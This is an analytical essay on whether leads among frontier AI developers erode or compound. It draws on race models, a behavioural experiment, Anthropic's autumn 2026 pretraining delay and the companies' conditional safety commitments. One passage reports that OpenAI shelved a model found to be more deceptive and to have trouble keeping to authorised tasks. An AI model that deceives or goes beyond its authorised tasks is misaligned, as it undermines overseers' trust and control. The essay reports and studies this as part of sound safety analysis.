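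The same figures suggest how much of the speed-up a follower gets from its own models. If AI now makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast, and that multiple has been growing at a continuously compounded rate of 40% a year, a follower three months behind would do research about 1.54 times as fast as without AI. It would get 77% of the leader's extra speed, and the other 23%, close to Sytsma's quarter, would be exclusive to the leader. A follower ten months behind would get only about 31%. The leader's exclusive share therefore rises with its lead, as a compounding lead requires, but it is small when rivals are close.

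### Selling the best model or keeping it private

Parker Whitfill, one of the economists behind the compute study, doubts that recursive self-improvement would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to help build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to help build GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a rival can use it to help build its own equivalent of GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. OpenAI could forbid this, but Whitfill questions whether it could enforce the ban legally or technically.

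A well-funded rival could afford to use GPT-8. The median OpenAI researcher uses over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a rival with 500 researchers could match that for about $75 million a year. The rival would get help with its research, but not necessarily OpenAI's training methods or enough chips to train GPT-9. OpenAI would also have GPT-8, probably before the rival did. Whitfill's example is therefore better evidence that rivals can share the speed-up than that they would overtake the leader.

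The leader can keep its advantage by keeping the model private, but it then gives up the revenue that would have paid for more compute. To illustrate the trade-off using Gan's square-root rule, suppose the leader and its rival start with equal research compute. The leader's best model makes research twice as fast, while the next-best model makes it 1.5 times as fast.

| Leader's choice | Leader's research speed | Rival's research speed | Ratio |
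|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model private | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Sells it and buys 50% more research compute | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| Sells it and doubles its research compute | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.41 |

Selling the model is better for the lead only if it pays for at least 78% more research compute, since (2.0 / 1.5)² ≈ 1.78. The further ahead a developer is, the stronger its reason to keep its best model private. The leader would lose little by selling if the next-best model were almost as good, but if that model were much worse, only a very large increase in revenue would make up for helping the rival.

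Keeping a model private also frees the chips that would have served customers. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 45% for customers. Moving all of the customers' share to research would make research 38% faster, raising the leader's advantage in the private case from 1.33 to 1.84. But the leader would lose its revenue from customers, so it couldn't keep this up without other funding. If the rival's compute doubled every six months while the leader's stopped growing, the rival would match the leader's research speed after about ten and a half months, even if neither side's models improved. A developer with patient investors could go without customer revenue for longer.

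Anthropic has tried both withholding its best model and selling it. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview with no plans to release it publicly, although the model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic reported, according to R&D World. By September Anthropic was selling its best model again. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards protect against misuse and wouldn't stop a rival from using Fable for ordinary programming or data analysis.

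The leader could compromise by using each model privately for a few months before selling it. Rivals would then always work with an older model than the leader, unless the leader also waited before using new models for its own research. The delay would matter more as research sped up, because each month would bring more progress. Competition limits how long the leader can wait, since another developer may sell an equally good model first.

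### How this loop compares with the others

A developer with a better model automatically has better AI research labour. It doesn't have to attract users or wait for revenue first, so a lead is more strongly linked to better research labour than to more user data or revenue. A lead improves a developer's synthetic data about as directly, but that data mainly improves the model's skills, whereas automated research can improve anything the developer works on, including the methods for making synthetic data.

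More AI labour still seems to speed up progress. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that user data drives progress, although it comes mostly from one company and from tasks with clear answers. Compute is the main constraint, which links this loop to the one based on revenue. A company could have the best AI system for research and still fall behind if it couldn't afford to run enough copies of it or test their ideas.

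Rivals can also automate research, using their own models, which may be only a few months behind, or buying access to the leader's. Close competition therefore keeps this loop weak even when AI is speeding up everyone's research. Of the four loops, research automation is still the most likely to make a lead compound, because its effect could grow quickly if one developer got well ahead and kept its best model private.

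Automated AI research hasn't yet stopped the leading country's lead from shrinking. Between December 2025 and July 2026, American developers' research sped up, yet the Chinese lag shrank, with a λ in months of about −0.9 a year. That is more than enough to cancel the 0.4 implied by METR's estimate. One fall is a poor guide to the next few years, but if automated research was already increasing the American lead, something else was reducing it by more.

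## How the durability of a lead changes the incentive to race

A developer's gain from speeding up depends partly on how long it would stay ahead. If rivals will match a new model within four months, arriving first brings at most four months of extra profit. If the lead will keep growing, arriving first could bring much more. A lasting lead also affects the followers, who have more reason to prevent it but less hope of catching up once it exists. Economists and others have modeled AI races with a risk of catastrophe. Few of these models let a lead shrink or grow, but their formulas can still help compare short-lived leads with lasting ones.

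### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It is how much more a working AI is worth to the team that builds it than to each of the others.

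Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

so the leader chooses exactly this much safety, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance. Halving e lowers the first figure to 60%. A leader can afford to be more careful when it is further ahead or when less depends on winning.

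The number of teams and what they know also affect the risk. The table shows the results of the model's formulas when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety. More teams usually raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and a team's low safety harms it only if it wins. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does. Only weak teams then take large risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

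*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

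Suppose a company gains 100 from winning and loses 400 in a catastrophe. If it stays out of the race, its rival's work still carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 100. If it joins, the risk rises to 30%, but it has a 50% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 50 = 85, so it joins, although both companies would be better off if neither took part.

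In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers. Danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes all of them less reckless. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on the model's other assumptions.

### When a racing developer accepts a delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a developer will accept it. The model covers a scenario of automated AI research that lasts 18 months at full speed. Each of N developers decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π.

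Let V be the amount by which total risk falls if every developer arrives a month later. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When that probability is 75%, a V of 1% lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

If only one developer waits a month, it lowers the total risk by just V/N. Its profits also arrive later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate, r, and it becomes less likely to win the prize. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much arriving first matters. If the developers are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N − 1)/N².

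Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by what the developer expects to have, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). The developer accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A rule that delayed every developer equally would not change anyone's odds of winning, and the developers as a group would take the full reduction in risk into account. They would therefore accept a month's delay whenever V was at least r.

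Gan's main example has three developers, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Under a common rule, they accept a month's delay if V is at least 0.25%. If they choose separately but have no prize to compete for, the threshold is 0.75%, because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Competing for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points, which raises the threshold to about 8.3%. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower a 75% risk by about two percentage points.

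| Case | V needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first counts half as much | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Arriving first counts twice as much | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
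| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Developers cannot spend more than 95% of compute on research because Gan reserves 5% for safety. Between the two extremes, speed is very sensitive to how much arrival counts, and halving its weight cuts research from 50% of compute to 8%. The last row also assumes that nobody outside the common rule can catch up. If competition from another country limited the delay to a year, as Gan assumes elsewhere, the best common rule would still leave a risk of 47%.

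Developers race because they compete for the prize and because they don't count all the danger they create. If each developer counted all the danger it created but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1% of compute and the risk to 33%. Competition accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competition accounts for 44%.

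The results for different numbers of developers depend on the assumption that each has its own compute but creates only 1/N of the danger. If each additional developer instead adds as much danger as each existing one, developers may slow down as their number grows. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises as the number of developers increases from one to five, which agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

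### Where the numbers come from

The 75% risk and the length of the scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. The 8.3% is therefore how much developers would have to care about winning if everything else in the scenario were right, not an estimate of how much real developers care.

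If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% the developers' best choice. Each month then carries so much danger that going faster can make a meaningful difference by shortening the exposure, so developers do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing as fast as they can. If κ keeps its original value, they choose the maximum of 95%.

The other failure matters more for durability. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, discounting and the shared danger alone push developers past 50%, even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The surveys do not assume such fast development, so their figures should be lower than the model's. But a developer that put its own risk at 5% to 10% would race hard whether or not leads lasted.

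The model also leaves out revenue from customers and holds each developer's research share constant throughout the race. A developer cannot speed up because it is behind or slow down because it is ahead, so Gan's published results compare only developers that start from equal positions.

### If every finding were public

Gan shows that publishing every capability finding immediately would remove the incentive to race. All developers would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the prize by going faster. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's progress and everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh a share of the benefit of speed against the same share of the risk, which brings the condition back to V ≥ r. Research would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone having to impose one.

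This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous. A team has a reason to hurry if it knows only that a rival is close, but not if it also has all of the rival's findings.

Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal because they come late and leave things out. With Gan's κ, a three-month delay before publication lets a developer gain up to three months on its rivals, which multiplies its odds against each by about 1.25. Within those three months, each extra month of lead is worth as much to the developer as it would be without publication, so publishing eventually does not remove the incentive to race. Developers also keep some research private. An open-weight release, for example, gives rivals a model but not necessarily the data and methods that produced it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that hidden progress lets a developer build a larger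 lead before its rivals can respond. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### Eroding, compounding and changing leads

Gan's formulas do not include λ, the growth rate of a lead, so applying them to eroding and compounding leads is an inference. Durability matters both before and after the prize is won, because a lead can shrink or grow in either period.

When leads erode, a developer loses part of any time it gains before the race ends. If a lead in months halves over an 18-month race (λ of about −0.46 a year), a month gained at the start is worth only half a month at the end. This resembles the case where arriving first counts half as much and research takes 8% of compute. If the lead doubles instead, the situation resembles the case where arriving first counts twice as much and research takes 95%. The comparison is rough because a developer gains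 much of its time later in the race, when the lead has less time left to shrink or grow.

After the finish, the prize is worth more if the winner stays ahead for longer. Suppose the winner earns an extra 10 a year at first, and that this amount then grows or shrinks at rate λ along with its lead. At Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, the prize is worth

10 / (0.03 − λ)

If Gan's main example corresponds to a λ of −0.09, Gan's results for smaller and larger prizes fill in the other two rows of the table.

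| λ a year after the finish | Value of the prize | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 28 | 8% | 49% |
| −0.09 | 83 | 50% | 75% |
| −0.01 | 250 | 95% | 81% |

All three of these leads are eroding, but the incentive to race differs greatly among them. A lead can be worth racing for without compounding, as long as it lasts long enough. Once λ reaches 0.03, the formula no longer gives a finite value, and only the size of the market limits the prize.

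When leads erode quickly, speed brings the leader extra profit for only a short time. The follower can close much of the gap by copying, and may even prefer to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage makes companies deploy AI too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

The race since 2023 has not been mild, though this reasoning suggests it should have been, because leads have been short. Developers may need the revenue that each new model brings, or they may expect a future lead to last longer than past ones. They may also think the danger is too low to justify slowing down. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies that think this keep going whatever their rivals do.

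Leapfrogging also makes first place less valuable. Since GPT-4, the company in first place has changed about 2.8 times a year. If being first earned a company an extra 10 a year and it lost the position at that rate, the position would be worth only 10 / (0.03 + 2.8), or about 3.5, where 0.03 is the discount rate. But a leader that expects leapfrogging cannot reduce its effort, and, as in Cabral's model, the follower gains more from trying a different method than from going faster with the leader's. Overtaking would also have a drawback for the follower. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that a follower stops benefiting from diffusion once it is ahead, since it has nobody left to copy.

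The incentive to race is strongest for both the leader and the follower when leads still erode but the first developer to pass some threshold will have a lead that compounds. Building AI that is good enough at research might be such a threshold. A one-month lead that grew at a continuous rate of 0.46 a year would become a ten-month lead after five years. The follower has as much to gain as the leader if it can still pass the threshold first.

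The pressure to race should also increase as the threshold approaches. With λ at −0.46 until then, a month gained two years early shrinks to 0.4 months by the threshold, while a month gained just before the threshold keeps its full value. Developers could therefore race moderately for years and then much harder, even if they care about winning just as much throughout.

The leader gains less from going faster once it has passed the threshold. The next table applies Gan's payoff formula to two developers, one of which is ahead, with the same κ and the same ratio of Π to B. It shows how much each developer's expected value would rise if it arrived a month earlier, leaving out discounting and the added danger.

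| Leader's head start | Leader's gain from one month | Follower's gain from one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 9 months | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 18 months | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 36 months | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Gaining or losing a month changes both developers' chances of winning by the same amount. But the leader already expects to win most of the time, so the change is smaller relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. With a head start of 18 months, the leader's incentive to race is about half what it would be if the two were level. It can then slow down and still expect to win, if it knows how far ahead it is and slowing down does not stop the feedback that was extending its lead.

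### Discouraged and reckless followers

In the table, the follower's incentive rises as it falls further behind, peaks at a gap of about nine months, and by 18 months is back to what it would be in a level race. Beyond that, it keeps falling. The exact distances depend on Gan's κ, but the pattern helps reconcile two opposite predictions about followers.

In the patent-race models, a follower with no realistic chance of winning quits to save its research costs. A follower in AI can also speed up by cutting safety. It risks little by doing so if most of the harm would fall on others, or if it expects to lose the race anyway.

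*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models how the gap between rival states affects the danger of a race. Each state decides whether to use a new technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. It can also choose between a safer version and a more powerful one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. If the follower is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If the follower is fairly capable and very hostile, it gambles on the riskier version, and the danger falls if it catches up.

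Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to build it first, but Russia might. The leader may also take more risk in response, partly to finish before the follower can use a dangerous version.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states, which each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. When one is ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the one behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A smaller advantage from winning makes it easier for both to pause. If leads erode, the advantage from winning is probably smaller, so this result also suggests that lasting leads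 make races harder to stop.

These claims about governments are predictions, and the most direct evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment with ordinary people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in their main analysis. They played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more.

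Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen unsafe development less often.

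In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the rate was 64%. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

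The prize may explain why the difference between 60% and 90% mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and doubles the prize from 50 to 100. That choice adds a risk of only 6.7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, so it is worth taking in both.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, those behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafely, the estimates are reversed, with those ahead more likely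 to do so again.

Both findings came from exploratory analysis, not from the registered predictions. The experiment also provides little evidence about durability, because a lead in the game did not grow or shrink on its own. Only the winner bore the risk, so the players had no shared catastrophe to avoid. The results are stronger evidence that one side's risk-taking encourages the other's than that falling behind makes people reckless.

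Some AI companies, such as Inflection AI and Adept, have behaved like discouraged followers and largely given up their independent work. Others, such as Meta and xAI, kept spending although they were behind. But a company can keep racing without cutting safety, and it can usually survive in second place. Hostile governments seem more likely to act recklessly, since each might see the other's victory as a disaster in itself.

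How long leads last could affect whether a country that is behind takes risks to catch up. If leads erode, it can catch up by copying and has less need to take risks. If it expects the leader's advantage to start compounding soon, waiting would lose it the chance to catch up, so it has more reason to take risks now. The best American and Chinese models were about four months apart in July 2026. On this reasoning, China was much closer to the point where a follower takes risks than to the point where it gives up.

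## Safety commitments a developer makes alone

A developer that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety by stopping training or holding a model back. If its rivals carry on at their usual pace, each month it waits costs it a month of lead. What that month is worth later depends on λ, the growth rate of the lead. In the equation dG/dt = λG, a pause of P months leaves the developer

P·e^(λt)

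months worse off after t years than if it had carried on. If λ is −0.5, the lost ground shrinks to 61% of P after one year and 8% after five. If λ is +0.5, it grows to 165% after one year and to about 12 times P after five. The table applies this to a developer that is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks (1.38 months).

| λ a year | Lead after a year without the pause | Lead after a year with the pause | Ground lost after one year | Ground lost after five years |
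|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.82 months | 0.98 months | 0.84 months | 3 days |
| +0.5 | 4.95 months | 2.67 months | 2.28 months | 17 months |

A developer therefore loses little by pausing when its lead is eroding, but loses a lot from the same pause when its lead is compounding. The danger is greatest when a compounding lead is shorter than the pause. A developer one month ahead that paused for six weeks would end up about 12 days behind, and its rival's lead would then start to compound.

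However, a developer can't save an eroding lead for later. At λ = −0.5, three months of lead shrink to 1.8 months within a year, whether or not the developer uses any of it. At λ = +0.5, the developer could wait a year and then pause for nearly five months without falling behind. Waiting may even be sensible, because the most dangerous work may come last. In the scenario behind Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. But a developer that expects a longer lead next year can use the same argument to postpone its pause every year.

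### The delays of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to work such as alignment.

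*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Judging by released models, Anthropic didn't even have a lead that long, since Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were close together at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic therefore risked falling to second place unless its private models were further ahead.

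The delay may have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, though. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have used in November. Even with λ at +0.5, a three-day loss would grow to only five days after a year.

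The estimate also means that the delay gave the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare. The delay's main value probably lies in what Anthropic's staff did with the six weeks. Better protection for the model's weights could matter a great deal, but a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure that benefit.

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Archimedes had no evidence for this, but outsiders can't rule it out from Amodei's announcement. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

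Anthropic made two other commitments at the same time. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on new capabilities, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public while it improves its safeguards, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

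Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps to it. It would push back full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to every new model, so its effects would start small and add up. If AI's contribution to research speed is growing by 40% a year, as METR's results roughly imply, researchers whose best model is always 14 days older work about 1.5% more slowly and lose about six days of progress a year. If the contribution grew three times as fast, they would lose about 17 days. The wait therefore slows researchers more as automated research speeds up, which is also when a lead is most likely to compound.

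Holding back a release costs Anthropic revenue, but unlike a delay on internal use, it can protect a technical lead because rivals can't use the model. It also complements such a delay. If Anthropic sold a new model immediately but waited 14 days to use it for capabilities research, its rivals could benefit from the model first.

OpenAI had also given up time that autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably delayed it by about a month. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost similar amounts of time, neither lost much ground to the other, but both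 gave Google a chance to catch up.

It is too early to tell whether pauses set a developer back much, although OpenAI was still near the top of the index in November, which fits the view that they don't. Two months after losing 30 days, a developer would be 28 days behind where it would otherwise have been if gaps shrink over time (λ = −0.5), and 33 days behind if they grow (λ = +0.5). Nobody could detect that five-day difference, because the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index equals about two and a half months of progress.

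### Whether rivals copy a careful developer

A pause sets a developer back less if rivals adopt the same practice. Amodei has long hoped for this and calls it a "Race to the Top". He says safety methods spread once a company publishes them, and responsible practices attract employees whom other companies also want. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

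Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, though a follower can also do it. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz (2026) makes this his main objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't justify the faster race. The objection is weaker against pausing, since a company that slows down isn't adding to the race.

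The history of safety frameworks supports both sides, because the frameworks spread but competition weakened the most demanding promise in the first one. Anthropic published that framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

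Gan's model shows what one developer could achieve if nobody copied it. Three developers start level, each with 50% of its compute in capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. One then cuts its research to a fixed share of its compute, and the other two choose their best response. The last column applies Gan's formula for the prize to these results. Before the cut, each developer had a 33% chance of winning the prize.

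| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all three slow | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

A developer acting alone achieves only 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. It also loses much of its chance of winning, and nearly all of that chance at the lowest research share. An 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe would still be a large benefit to everyone else.

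The rivals slow down in all three cases, but this depends on the size of the prize. When one developer falls back, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three developers, the remaining two also have a reason to speed up, because the race between them is closer to even and an extra month has more effect on who wins.

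If the restrained developer drops out completely, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to a half. In Gan's main numbers, the prize is worth three times B, the business each developer keeps if it survives. A rival's gain from arriving a month earlier then falls from 2.5% to about 2.3% of what it expects to have. If the prize were worth only half of B, the gain would rise from 0.71% to 0.75%.

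Gan finds that when one developer cuts its research slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize divided by B is more than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is 0 with two developers, 3 with three and 8 with four. One developer's restraint is therefore most likely to slow the race when only two companies are competing.

Durability therefore has two opposite effects. When a lead lasts longer, a developer gives up more by pausing, but the prize is also larger, which makes rivals more likely to slow down in response. In the previous section's example, if the prize lost value at 33% a year after the finish, it would be worth about B. With three developers, rivals would then speed up slightly after a small cut. If the prize lost only 1% a year, it would be worth about nine times B, but rivals still might not slow down, because they would start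 at Gan's ceiling of 95% and could prefer to stay there.

A developer may also refuse to pause because it thinks its rivals are more dangerous. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, gives the example of a company that expects things to go well 80% of the time if it builds advanced AI first and 60% of the time if somebody else does. Giving up completely would be a bad bet for that company, but a short pause might not be. Suppose three such developers are level and one pauses for six weeks, after which the ground it lost has a year to shrink or grow before the race ends. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.9% if leads erode (λ = −0.5), and to 29.7% if they compound (λ = +0.5). The pause is worthwhile if it raises the 80% chance of a good outcome by at least 0.9 points in the first case, or 2.5 points in the second. Six weeks of security and alignment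 work could plausibly achieve the smaller improvement, and perhaps the larger one.

### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A company can make its safety promises conditional on what its rivals do, so that it doesn't fall behind by acting alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to look for security threats. This work takes money and staff, but Anthropic can do it while it continues to build models. Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry-wide standard, which could require it to stop building them.

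Three commitments in the policy depend on competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version) also include conditions about other developers.

| Commitment | When it applies | Effect on a leader | Effect on a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | It delays until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant | None |
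| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near that level can make such a case | It delays until its safety is at least as good as theirs | The same |
| Anthropic: general upleveling | A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic about the same or less | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay | The same |
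| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None until a rival releases such a system | It may relax its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not apply its own in full | The same |

Of the commitments in these documents, Anthropic's promise about what it will do when it is in the lead comes closest to a promise to use a lead for safety. It also limits how much of the lead Anthropic must give up. If Anthropic were three months ahead and considered a lead of less than one month insignificant, it would have to pause for at most about two months.

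If leads erode, this promise would rarely take effect. Rivals have matched OpenAI's best models within 47 to 104 days in recent years, and they keep their strongest models private, so "clear evidence" that no competitor is close would be hard to find. If a lead compounds, the evidence would be easier to find and the pause could be much longer. Anthropic has therefore promised to pause mainly when it would give up the most future lead by doing so. A pause would also be most useful then, because the company could make real progress on safety before anyone caught up.

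The part of the condition about Anthropic's own models may already apply. The policy counts AI as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. But with OpenAI so close, Anthropic could hardly claim that no competitor would soon have a similar model, so the November delay looks voluntary rather than required by the policy.

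Anthropic may also recognise the threshold too late. It has admitted in its filings that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. If a lead starts to compound at about that point, each month of delay in recognising the threshold increases what Anthropic would give up by making the same pause.

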